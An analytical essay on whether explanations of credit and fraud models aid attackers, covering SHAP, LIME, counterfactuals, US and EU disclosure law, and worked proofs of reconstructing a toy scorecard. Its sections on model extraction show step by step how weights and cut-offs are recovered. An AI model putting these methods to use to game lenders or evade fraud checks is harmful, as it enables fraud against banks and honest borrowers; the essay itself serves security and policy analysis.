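# Explanations of credit and fraud models as an aid to attackers

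## How credit and fraud models explain their decisions, and what an attacker could want from them

A credit model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. A fraud model estimates how likely a payment is to be unauthorized. Banks, card companies and online lenders rely on both, and they explain the models' outputs to customers whose applications fail, to analysts who must decide whether a suspicious payment goes through, and to the staff and auditors who check that the models work. Every explanation reveals some information about the model. An attacker may be able to use that information to copy the model, use a stolen card without being detected, or change an application just enough to get it approved. How much the explanations help is harder to say, since an attacker can already learn something from the decisions alone.

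### Scores, cut-offs and boundaries

Most credit and fraud models combine their inputs into a single score. A higher credit score usually means lower risk, while a higher fraud score usually means stronger suspicion. The firm then chooses a cut-off, the score at which the decision changes. The statistics don't determine where the cut-off lies. According to the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), a handbook for US bank examiners, banks set cut-offs according to how much risk they are willing to take, so two banks with the same model can decide differently about the same person.

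Fraud models work from sparser and less familiar data than credit models do. Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, trained eight models on a public set of card transactions, 3.49% of them fraudulent. The inputs included the amount, the product, the device, the type and issuer of the card, the email domains of buyer and recipient, and whether names and addresses matched. Six of the models learned from transactions labelled fraudulent or genuine. The other two had no labels and scored how unusual a transaction looked, so a fraud score is not always a probability of fraud. The researchers used only 24 of the 433 available inputs, choosing ones that had some description. The data's providers had not explained all of the inputs, citing security terms.

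A small invented scorecard shows the moving parts. Suppose a lender computes

score = 500 + 10 × years of credit history − 2 × card utilisation − 15 × recent applications

where utilisation is the percentage of the card limit in use, and approves anyone who reaches 520. An applicant with 6 years of history, 45% utilisation and 2 recent applications scores 500 + 60 − 90 − 30 = 440, and the lender declines. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision changes. On this scorecard it consists of every applicant for whom 10 × years − 2 × utilisation − 15 × applications equals 20, which is a flat plane in the space of the three inputs. A model built from hundreds of decision trees has a jagged boundary that nobody could draw, but the idea is the same.

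### One decline, explained four ways

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, is a feature attribution: it gives each input a number for how much that input moved this particular output up or down. The method starts from the output one would expect knowing nothing about the applicant, and divides the gap between that and the actual output among the inputs. Write v(S) for the expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known, and F for the set of all inputs. The SHAP value of input i is then

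$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The method reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much the expected output changes when input i is revealed, and averages that change over every possible order. These averages are Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint result. For a linear score with independent inputs, the order makes no difference, and an input's Shapley value equals its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The calculation below assumes that the average applicant has 10 years of history, 30% utilisation and 1 recent application.

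| Input | Points per unit | This applicant | Average applicant | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of credit history | +10 | 6 | 10 | −40 |
| Card utilisation (%) | −2 | 45 | 30 | −30 |
| Recent applications | −15 | 2 | 1 | −15 |
| Score | | 440 | 525 | −85 |

SHAP explains the difference between the applicant's score and the average applicant's score, without using the cut-off of 520. Someone who sees only the last column therefore can't tell how far the applicant is from approval.

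The SHAP values also depend on the background data, the sample of cases that supplies the average. If the average member of a different sample has 8 years of history, 20% utilisation and 1 application, that person also scores 525 and the gap is still −85. But the SHAP values become −20, −50 and −15, so utilisation replaces credit history as the largest contributor. Choosing the background data is harder in fraud detection because no natural reference exists. Psychoula and colleagues compared one fraudulent transaction first with genuine payments only and then with fraudulent ones only. The explanations of the random forest, the boosted trees and the neural network changed more than those of the simpler models. One transaction is weak evidence, but the scorecard example shows that the choice of background data can change the explanation of even a simple model.

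*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a different attribution method, LIME. It generates many variations on a case, runs the model on each, and weights them by their closeness to the original. It then fits a simple model, typically a linear one, to the results, and the coefficients of that model are the explanation. Applied to the scorecard's raw inputs with an ordinary least-squares fit, LIME would return 10, −2 and −15, the lender's own weights. This requires access to the scores. If the model returns only "approve" or "decline", modest variations on an applicant 80 points short of the cut-off are all declined, and the fitted line is flat. LIME can then detect the effect of the inputs only if some variations cross the decision boundary.

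A counterfactual explanation names a nearby input that would have received the other decision, instead of giving an attribution. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the idea for automated decisions about people in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. For the scorecard applicant, one counterfactual is "with utilisation of 5%, we would have approved you", since a drop of 40 percentage points, at 2 points each, makes up the missing 80. Fourteen years of credit history would also be enough, as would 20% utilisation with no recent applications. Cutting applications to zero would not be enough on its own, because it adds only 30 points. Which counterfactual is nearest depends on how one weighs a year of history against a percentage point of utilisation.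 Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that the usual method, scaling each input by its spread in the data, has little to do with how hard a change is for the applicant.

They also point out that a counterfactual assumes nothing else changes, although in practice other things do. If the lender counts the failed application as a recent one, our applicant will have three recent applications when they reapply, and will score 505 at 5% utilisation.

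Principal reasons, the short list of factors that a US lender gives a declined applicant, are the oldest and vaguest of the four. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, in which the US consumer finance regulator interprets the rule on credit denials, allows lenders to give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the residence was too short. It also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. One method it accepts for choosing reasons is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. On the scorecard, the applicant has 60 points against an average of 100 for history, −90 against −60 for utilisation and −30 against −15 for applications. The shortfalls of 40, 30 and 15 equal the SHAP values. The other method it names compares the applicant with those who only just passed, which amounts to changing the background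 data. The applicant gets the names of the factors but none of the figures. Barocas and colleagues add that nobody outside the firms really knows whether lenders use either method.

The four explanations expose different things. Principal reasons reveal which inputs the model uses and roughly which of them counted against the applicant. SHAP values give the size of each input's contribution, relative to some average. LIME gives local slopes. Only a counterfactual gives a point on or just past the decision boundary, though it reveals no weights.

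### Who gets to see what

The declined loan applicant normally receives only principal reasons. For the scorecard, these are "length of credit history, card utilisation, recent applications", without the weights, the average applicant or the cut-off. Some firms go further, such as Credit Karma, a consumer finance site with a simulator that lets people change their details and see how an estimated score changes. Barocas and colleagues see such tools, and sets of diverse counterfactuals, as the most promising ways to make explanations useful, but warn that either may disclose enough to reconstruct the model.

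A cardholder whose payment is refused on suspicion of fraud is usually not told the reason. When the payments company Stripe suspects fraud, it returns a code to the merchant and instructs the merchant to present the refusal to the customer as a generic decline. When the bank that issued the card refuses the payment, Stripe passes on to the merchant whatever the bank disclosed. This may be a specific cause, such as insufficient funds, but some codes mean only that the bank gave no reason. Even the most detailed code gives only a category and doesn't show which inputs drove the score. Still, a criminal who runs a merchant account can see these codes and so learn more than a cardholder would.

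Fraud analysts see far more, because they have to judge whether the model was right. A typical display ranks the ten inputs that contributed most to an alert, each with a SHAP or LIME value. The time needed to compute explanations limits what analysts get. Psychoula and colleagues found that one SHAP explanation with a background sample of 600 transactions took about 4 seconds for logistic regression and 2 minutes for boosted trees, while LIME took 4 to 5 seconds whatever the model. They suggest LIME for live decisions and SHAP for compliance work afterwards.

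Validators and auditors, who test the model for the bank or its supervisors, may have the whole scorecard, including its formula, averages and cut-off. They learn nothing secret about the model from an explanation, though a thief who got hold of their files would learn a great deal.

The last recipient is a firm that rents a model from a prediction service and sends it cases over the internet. The service returns a decision or a score for each case, and some services also return a feature attribution or a counterfactual. Unlike a loan applicant, who has one credit history to submit, this customer can submit ten thousand imaginary ones and choose each based on the previous answer.

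### Gaming, evasion and model extraction

Gaming means changing what a model measures without changing what it is meant to predict. Applicants do this themselves, perhaps with a paid adviser's help. Suppose the scorecard applicant owes £4,500 on a card with a £10,000 limit and must cut the balance to £500 to reach 5% utilisation. Paying off £4,000 from her earnings would raise her score by 80 points and probably make her a better risk. Borrowing the £4,000 from a cousin for the week of the application would raise her score just as much without improving her ability to repay. Barocas and colleagues treat gaming as a special case of a wider gap between the features that explanations refer to and the actions that people choose, since several actions can change the same feature. The same sentence in a lender's letter can prompt either action, so the lender cannot help applicants improve honestly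 without some risk of helping them game the score. Wachter and colleagues list the fear of gaming among the reasons firms give for keeping their models secret.

Evasion is altering an input so that the model misclassifies it. A card thief, for example, can vary the amount, the device or the email address until a payment goes through, though the payment is fraudulent whatever score it gets. An applicant who invents an employer is doing the same to a credit model. The explanation most useful to these attackers is the one on the analyst's screen, because it shows which details led the model to flag the last attempt.

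In model extraction, an attacker tries to obtain the model itself or a working copy. The attacker submits inputs (queries), collects the answers and trains a surrogate model on them. Success is usually measured by fidelity, the share of test cases on which the surrogate and the original reach the same decision. A competitor might do this to obtain a scoring model without years of repayment records. A fraud ring might do it to test payments against the surrogate on its own computer, where failed attempts trigger no alerts. Extraction can therefore be a first step towards evasion or gaming, and a firm that worries only about its trade secrets may underestimate the risk.

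### How the explanation reaches the attacker

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy models or expose private data, and found five ways the explanation reaches the attacker. In the simplest, the attacker submits a case and the service returns the explanation with the decision. Nearly all the reviewed studies of model copying assume this, though it fits a prediction service better than a bank's fraud desk.

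On the second route, the firm releases no explanation and the attacker computes one from the model's decisions. LIME requires only the ability to query the model, so switching off the explanation feature does not prevent this. The process is slow, however, because each explanation takes many queries. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples per explanation when they timed LIME. An attacker could submit that many queries through a fast interface, but not by filling in loan applications.

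The remaining routes don't require the attacker to query the model, so limits on the number of queries don't block them. An explanation written for another person can leak if it is stolen or intercepted, or if that person posts it online. An insider can see explanations, or the quantities behind them, while building and checking the model. A firm may also publish a global summary, such as a simplified model that imitates the real one across all cases, and that summary stays in circulation permanently. Because the attacker may not be the person who made the query, Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to state who made it, whose record the explanation concerns and who the attacker is. A declined applicant who uses her own letter for an attack fills all three roles, while a thief with other people's letters is only the attacker.

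### Added leakage

Attackers who have an explanation also have the decision that came with it, so the success of their attack overstates what the explanation contributed. The quantity of interest is the difference

added leakage = M(with explanation) − M(without explanation)

where M measures the success of one and the same attacker, with the same number of queries and the same prior knowledge on both sides. Oksuz and colleagues, who call it marginal leakage, leave M open. For extraction it could be fidelity after a fixed number of queries. For evasion it could be the share of fraudulent payments that get through, and for gaming the share of applicants who win approval without becoming better risks.

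Few experiments isolate how much an explanation adds to what an attacker can learn. A typical attack paper combines explanations with a better way of choosing queries, a stronger surrogate or extra data, then compares the combination with an older attack. Oksuz and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues on working out which images a model had trained on. The new attack, guided by explanations, did far better than earlier ones, but so did a version that kept the procedure of repeatedly altering the image and dropped the explanations. Similarly, rebuilding the scorecard from SHAP values would prove little about the explanations' contribution if the service also returned scores, because four well-chosen scores are enough to work out the scorecard's four unknown numbers. On the second route, attackers derive the explanation from decisions they already hold, so it leaks nothing more.

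One request for a SHAP explanation can make the service evaluate the model thousands of times, and it gives the attacker a list of numbers, whereas a plain query returns a single word. The request should count as one query if the defender limits the number of requests, but as thousands if the defender limits computing time.

The added leakage can fall from almost 100 percentage points to zero as the attacker makes more queries. Suppose the attacker wants the highest utilisation, in whole percentage points, at which the model approves someone with 6 years of history and 2 applications, and has seen one decline at 45%. That leaves 46 possible answers: 0% to 44%, or no approval at any utilisation. A guess is right about 2% of the time. The counterfactual "5%" gives the attacker the answer every time, so the added leakage is about 98 percentage points. With six more queries, the attacker can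 always find the answer without the counterfactual by halving the range each time (trying 22%, then 11%, and so on), so the added leakage is zero.

A user of a prediction service can send those six queries in a second, but the applicant can't, because she would have to change her actual card balance before each attempt. Each attempt that the lender counts as a recent application also takes 15 points off her score. After one more, her score would be 515 even with zero utilisation.

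## What the law makes lenders disclose and what fraud teams may withhold

A loan applicant who can't query a model repeatedly depends on what the lender tells her, and the law sets a minimum for what the lender must disclose. American law requires lenders to name the main factors behind a refusal. European law requires more and leaves much of the detail to courts and data protection authorities. Disclosure duties also apply to fraud models, but they are weaker.

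### Denial letters in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant a statement of reasons or tell her how to get one. The statement must be specific and give the principal reasons. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide by the trade association America's Credit Unions for its members, explains that under Regulation B the lender can't simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score.

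The regulation forbids lenders from explaining a refusal with "Your score was too low." That explanation would help an attacker least, because it would reveal almost nothing beyond the refusal itself. Lenders must instead name at least one factor that counted in the decision.

A lender's statement of reasons can be brief, since the CFPB's commentary on Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons and accepts the bare names of the factors. But the lender can't protect its model by giving false reasons, because the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A bank that named a false factor to confuse fraudsters would break this rule for its honest applicants too.

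The CFPB later issued two circulars on how these duties apply to newer models. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) says that a lender must give specific reasons for a refusal even if its algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify those reasons. A 2023 circular covers the sample forms on which many lenders base their lists of reasons.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It gave three reasons: it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, it was cutting back its own enforcement, and firms had no strong claim to rely on documents that were never binding. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), a summary by the consumer-law organisation NCLC,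 points out that the notice doesn't dispute the content of any of the documents. The CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

The withdrawal did not change the Act or the regulation. A lender with a model it can't explain must still give the applicant specific reasons, but it has less reason to worry about the CFPB if those reasons lack detail. Other federal and state agencies also enforce these rules, so the practical effect is hard to judge. If the withdrawal affects attackers at all, it probably gives them slightly less information.

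### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, goes further. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The main authority on that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, an Austrian operator refused a customer, CK, a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. Despite the refusal, this information suggested that her credit standing was very good.

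An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not explained itself properly. The city authorities declined to enforce the ruling because they thought the firm had done enough. CK challenged their decision in a Vienna court, which asked an expert what the firm would have to hand over. Applying the expert's list to the invented scorecard shows that it would have revealed most of the model.

| What the expert required | On the scorecard | Its use to someone copying the model |
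|---|---|---|
| The personal data that went into each factor | 6 years, 45%, 2 applications | Shows which inputs the model uses |
| The mathematical formula | 500 + 10 × years − 2 × utilisation − 15 × applications | Is the model |
| The value the person received for each factor | +60, −90, −30 | Gives the weights, after division by her data |
| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | None, since every change counts | Shows which changes to an input make no difference |
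| Scores from the six months before and after, under the same rule | A year of other applicants' scores | Gives a sample for checking the copy |

The Court of Justice instead held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either. The judgment doesn't address the expert's list item by item or forbid firms to disclose their formulas, but a firm that prefers to withhold its formula can now cite the judgment as good authority.

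The Court reached that result out of concern for the reader of the explanation, and the risk that someone might copy the model played no part in its reasoning. The judges wrote that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual, and it may be more useful to some attackers than a formula would be. National courts may also accept other kinds of explanation.

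How much such a letter reveals depends on what "result" means. If it means the decision, the scorecard applicant learns that the lender would have approved her at 5% utilisation, which is a point on the decision boundary. It could plausibly mean the score instead, since the Court's example of a result is a credit profile. She might then learn that ten percentage points less utilisation would have added 20 points, another year of history 10 points, and one application fewer 15 points. Those three figures, her own data and her score of 440 are enough to work out the whole scorecard, but not the cut-off. A letter that gave both kinds of information would reveal the cut-off as well. Real models are seldom this simple, but the example shows that a sentence in plain language can reveal as much as a formula.

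The GDPR also limits how fast anyone can collect such explanations. Each person has a right to an explanation concerning her own data, and recital 63 provides for exercising the right of access "at reasonable intervals". An attacker working alone gets one explanation at a time, about a record she can't freely invent. But a fraud ring could pool the letters of many people, since Article 15 doesn't require recipients to keep them confidential. Articles 13 and 14 also require a more general disclosure, in which firms give people meaningful information about the logic of such decisions whether or not they ask for it.

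As in the United States, the explanation must describe what the firm actually did, which rules out decoys. The Court added that if CK's real profile differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet showed her, the firm would have to explain how it had arrived at the real one.

### Trade secrets and the fear of gaming

Dun & Bradstreet argued that anything beyond what it had already told CK was a trade secret. Austrian law seemed to support this argument, because one provision, as a rule, denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR precludes such a provision. EU law requires the interests to be weighed in each case, and a member state can't fix the outcome in advance.

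If the firm believes that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The GDPR binds the authorities' staff to professional secrecy. The authority or court can allow full or partial disclosure, but the Court repeated the warning in recital 63 that protecting trade secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

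Under EU law, information is a trade secret if people in the trade don't generally know it and can't readily get it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can meet all three conditions. A rule of thumb that loan brokers have worked out by comparing refusals has a weaker claim, since people in the trade already know it. Although the judgment doesn't go this far, the definition leads to a question similar to the one behind added leakage, which is what an explanation would reveal that outsiders can't already find out.

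It also doesn't discuss the concern that applicants will game the model. A lender raising this concern under Article 15 would have to present it as a matter of trade secrecy or of harm to the rights of others. It could argue that low credit utilisation predicts repayment only while applicants aren't aiming for it. Once they know that 5% utilisation wins approval, some will borrow from a relative for a week to get there. The lender will lose money on them and recover its losses by charging honest borrowers higher rates. On this view, the threshold has commercial value because it is secret, and keeping it secret also protects other customers.

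The reply starts from the right's purpose, which in the Court's account is to let people state their view of an automated decision and contest it. They can't do this without knowing the reasons. CK, for example, was refused on the ground that her credit was bad, but the firm's information suggested that it was very good, and she had no way to reconcile the two. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation, argues more broadly that opaque decisions leave consumers unable to challenge errors and discrimination, and firms without adequate scrutiny.

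This reply seems decisive against total secrecy but weaker against withholding thresholds. To contest a mistake, an applicant needs to know which of her data counted and in which direction. She seldom needs to know that the threshold is 5% rather than 8%, whereas someone planning to borrow from a cousin does. The lender's argument also has a weakness, because in its general form it would justify withholding any explanation accurate enough to act on. An authority deciding on a particular disclosure would need evidence of how much it helps a dishonest applicant beyond what she can already learn from refusals. American law avoids this case-by-case inquiry with one compromise for all lenders, who must name the factors but may withhold the thresholds.

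### The exemption for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation but exempts fraud teams. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, consolidated to July 2026, a person has this right when a firm makes a decision affecting her based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The firm must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

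Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence for fully automated refusals. The article matters more when a loan officer makes the decision using a score. It may also require less disclosure than the GDPR does, because "main elements" could mean little more than the principal reasons in an American refusal letter, and the text doesn't mention how different data would have changed the outcome.

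The high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The Act includes credit scoring because, according to recital 58, the scores determine people's access to money, housing and other essential services and may perpetuate discrimination. Article 86 may therefore require a bank to give an explanation to a declined borrower but not to a cardholder whose payment its fraud model has blocked.

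Credit and fraud models sometimes overlap. An applicant who invents an employer is both a fraud risk and a credit risk, and one system may well score both. In May 2026 the European Commission consulted on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which deal with such cases. The law firm William Fry stresses in its note on the draft, *High risk AI in financial services*, that classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The firm adds that insurers get no equivalent exemption for fraud detection. A system that prices life or health insurance remains high-risk even if it can also detect fraud, unless the fraud function is a separate system with its own purpose.

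The date from which applicants can use Article 86 is uncertain. A consumer manual from the Austrian social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gives 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, has since postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the *National Law Review* reported in July 2026. The consolidated text of Article 86 shows no amendment. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so a lender might argue that the right can't begin before the duties on those systems do.

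The GDPR's provisions on automated decisions contain no exemption like the one in the AI Act, so fraud teams are not completely free of the duty to explain their decisions. But Article 22 covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A single blocked card payment may be too minor to qualify, though closing an account on suspicion of fraud might well qualify. If an analyst really makes the decision, it is not solely automated. Fraud teams that send their serious cases to analysts may therefore have to explain less to customers, even though the analysts see detailed explanations.

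Article 23 also allows national legislators to restrict the right by law if the restriction respects the essence of the right and is necessary and proportionate for one of the aims listed there, such as protecting the rights and freedoms of others. Where relevant, the law must provide for telling people about the restriction, unless telling them would defeat its purpose. That exception suits fraud detection, because telling a suspect that the bank is withholding information would reveal that the bank suspects her. However, a bank can rely on Article 23 only if a statute provides for the restriction, and after the judgment in CK's case, a statute that routinely refused access would be open to challenge.

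### What supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors also want explanations, but their purpose is to check that a bank understands its own models. The resulting documents go to validators, auditors and examiners. The current US text is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued jointly on 17 April 2026. It replaces guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The agencies aim it mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It excludes generative and agentic AI but covers conventional machine-learning models for credit and fraud.

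The agencies say little about explanations in the new guidance. They mention "interpretability measures" once, as one way to check that a model is conceptually sound when its theory is hard to assess directly. They also expect banks to keep adequate documentation and an inventory of their models, but they don't discuss how a thief could use either, and they never treat explanations as a security risk.

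US regulators rescinded some more explicit material at the same time. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists among the rescinded documents the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and its handbook booklet on model risk. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, says the booklet had told banks to determine whether a model's explainability was appropriate to its use. The institute advises financial supervisors worldwide, but the paper gives only its authors' views.

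Pérez-Cruz and colleagues discuss explanations at much greater length than the American agencies do. They describe SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals, and report a British survey in which financial firms said they used feature importance and SHAP most. They warn that an explanation may misdescribe the model, change drastically after a small change in the input, or fail to hold for other cases. They add that there is no accepted standard for telling whether an explanation is correct, and that a firm can manipulate a model so that its explanations look innocent.

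All of these are dangers to someone who relies on the explanation in good faith. The paper doesn't consider a reader who uses an accurate explanation against the firm, and several of its recommendations would disclose more information. The authors suggest that supervisors may need to require a set of explanation methods for complex models, because a single one may not be informative enough. For ordinary customers, they think counterfactuals may work best, such as telling a mortgage applicant that the bank would have approved her if her average debt had been 15% lower. They also want explanations tailored to each audience, with more technical detail for supervisors than for consumers. This is meant to help each reader understand the explanation, but it would also limit the most revealing details to fewer people.

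## What mathematics proves about rebuilding a model from its explanations

A bank that wants to limit the most revealing details to a few readers must first know which details those are. One can calculate this for simple models, and for some complex ones researchers have proved how many explanations an attacker needs to rebuild the model. Each result assumes a particular oracle, a source that answers certain questions about the model. Some of these oracles resemble a prediction service much more than a lender's letter or a fraud analyst's screen.

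### Two SHAP reports and a linear scorecard

The score in a linear model is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. The model's gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes as each input changes, is the list of weights and is the same for every applicant. For the scorecard in the first section, it is (10, −2, −15). One query to a service that returns gradients therefore reveals every weight, as Milli, Schmidt and colleagues pointed out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018). If the service reports a probability p from a logistic regression instead of a score, the gradient is the weights multiplied by p(1 − p), and the attacker only has to divide by that factor to recover them.

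With SHAP values, the attacker needs two reports. In symbols, the first section's rule for independent inputs is φᵢ(x) = wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), where wᵢ is the weight and mᵢ the average. A single report leaves both of these unknown. A report on a second applicant x′, computed with the same background data, contains the same average, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$w_i = \frac{\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(x')}{x_i - x'_i}$$

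Suppose the second applicant has 8 years of history, 60% utilisation and no recent applications.

| Input | First applicant | SHAP value | Second applicant | SHAP value | Change in SHAP value ÷ change in input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of credit history | 6 | −40 | 8 | −20 | 20 ÷ 2 = 10 |
| Card utilisation (%) | 45 | −30 | 60 | −60 | −30 ÷ 15 = −2 |
| Recent applications | 2 | −15 | 0 | +15 | 30 ÷ −2 = −15 |

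The first applicant's score of 440 then gives the constant, since 440 − 60 + 90 + 30 = 500. The attacker can also work out the average applicant's values (10 years, 30%, 1 application), and so learns something about the lender's customers. If both applicants had made two recent applications, the attacker would need a third report to find the weight on applications. The simple formula fails for versions of SHAP that allow for correlations between inputs.

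A fraud analyst's screen comes close to this oracle. It shows SHAP values next to the details of real payments, and two alerts would reveal a linear model's weight for every input shown in both. An analyst who sees only the ten largest contributions would need more alerts to cover the remaining inputs. A lender's letter contains no SHAP values.

Two SHAP reports are enough to recover the scorecard, which would otherwise take four well-chosen scores. The reduction in queries grows with the number of inputs. A model with 24 inputs would take 25 scores but still only two SHAP reports. This matters to someone who has to collect reports from real people, but hardly at all to a customer of a prediction service.

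### Finding the cut-off

The two SHAP reports don't contain the cut-off. The lender declined both applicants, who scored 440 and 460, so the attacker knows only that the cut-off is above 460. The halving search from the first section uses six queries about the first applicant's utilisation to find that the lender approves at 5% and declines at 6%. Each percentage point is worth 2 points of score, so the cut-off must be above 518 and no higher than 520. One exact counterfactual, "5%", gives the attacker 520 without the search.

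A lender that printed its SHAP values would, however, disclose the cut-off along with the weights if the background data consisted of applicants who only just passed. The CFPB's commentary accepts comparison with such applicants as a way to choose reasons. Their average score is close to the cut-off, so the SHAP values add up to roughly the applicant's distance from approval.

Decisions alone can also reveal the whole boundary. Each halving search finds one point on it, and three suitable points determine a plane. The first search found that the highest utilisation that wins approval is 5% with 6 years of history and 2 applications. The limit is 15% with 8 years and 2 applications, and 12.5% with 6 years and 1 application. Two more years of history therefore raise the limit by 10 percentage points, and one fewer application raises it by 7.5. This takes about 20 queries, with a small error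 if the service accepts only whole percentages. An attacker cannot tell from decisions whether a year adds 10 or 20 points to the score, but does not need to know this if the only aim is to get approvals.

Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek proved in 2005 that such searches work for linear classifiers in general. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as showing that the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the precision the attacker wants. So if an attacker can query a linear model freely, a SHAP explanation mostly saves time.

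### How much a ranked list of reasons reveals

A refusal letter has no numbers to subtract. Suppose the lender ranks its reasons by how many points the applicant fell below the average, and call the points for a year of history a, the points lost per percentage point of utilisation b, and the points lost per application c. The first applicant is 4 years, 15 percentage points and 1 application worse than average. Her letter lists history, utilisation and applications in that order, which tells the attacker that

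4a ≥ 15b ≥ c.

The true values (10, 2 and 15) satisfy this, but so do 10, 1 and 1, which describe a very different scorecard. The attacker needs the averages to get even this far, and they aren't in the letter.

The second applicant is 2 years and 30 percentage points worse than average, and her letter lists utilisation first, so 30b ≥ 2a. Together, the two letters show that b is between 1/15 and 4/15 of a, and its true value is 1/5 of a. SHAP reports on the same two people gave the exact weights.

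More letters would narrow the range, and an attacker who could invent applicants might halve it with each letter. A letter that ranks four reasons out of 24 possible ones can take 255,024 forms, so it gives the attacker at most as much information as 18 answers to yes-or-no questions. The decision itself is one such answer. A list of 24 SHAP values, each to three significant figures, could give as much information as about 240 answers. An unranked letter reveals less than a ranked one, and neither kind gives any information about the cut-off beyond the refusal itself.

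### Counterfactuals of linear models

A lender that gives counterfactuals may reveal much more. Otto and colleagues study linear classifiers, which they note are still common in banking because regulators favour models that people can interpret. Their results also cover logistic regression, since a cut-off on the probability is equivalent to a cut-off on the weighted sum of the inputs. They assume an oracle that accepts any combination of real numbers as an applicant and returns the nearest point on the decision boundary. The attacker must also know which distance measure the oracle uses, and the number of counterfactuals she needs depends heavily on that measure.

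With ordinary straight-line distance, one counterfactual is enough to recover a linear model's boundary. The shortest path from a point to a plane meets the plane at a right angle, which for a linear model is the direction of the weights. On the scorecard, the nearest boundary point to (6, 45, 2) is about (8.43, 44.51, −1.65). The changes are +2.43, −0.49 and −3.65, so the weights are in the ratio 10 to −2 to −15. This ratio and the boundary point give the attacker the whole boundary, though again without the scale of the points. The proof extends to any distance measure that has a gradient everywhere except at zero.

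The example also includes a negative number of applications, minus 1.65, which is impossible, so this oracle is very different from a lender's letter. Otto and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't cover categories, yes-or-no inputs or facts that an applicant can't change. The proofs also don't cover counterfactuals that are only approximately the nearest, which is what most software returns.

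If the oracle instead measures distance by adding up the absolute changes in the inputs, there is always a nearest counterfactual that changes only one input, such as "With utilisation of 5%, we would have approved you." This gives the attacker a point on the boundary but not the boundary's direction, so she needs more counterfactuals, p + 1 for a model with p inputs, or four for the scorecard. Advice to change one thing is probably also the easiest for a customer to follow, so in this case the more usable explanation also reveals less about the model.

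A lender might also offer a robust counterfactual, which leaves a safety margin so that a small later change doesn't turn the approval back into a refusal. The attacker then has to know which side of the boundary the original applicant was on, so Otto and colleagues count one extra decision query for each counterfactual. They call this an additional layer of privacy, but it seems to add little, because a lender's counterfactual comes with a refusal, which already tells the attacker the side. Their proof also requires the attacker to know the width of the margin. But if the distance measure is smooth, the counterfactual would still reveal the direction of the weights even if the lender kept the width secret, and the attacker could then find the cut-off by binary search.

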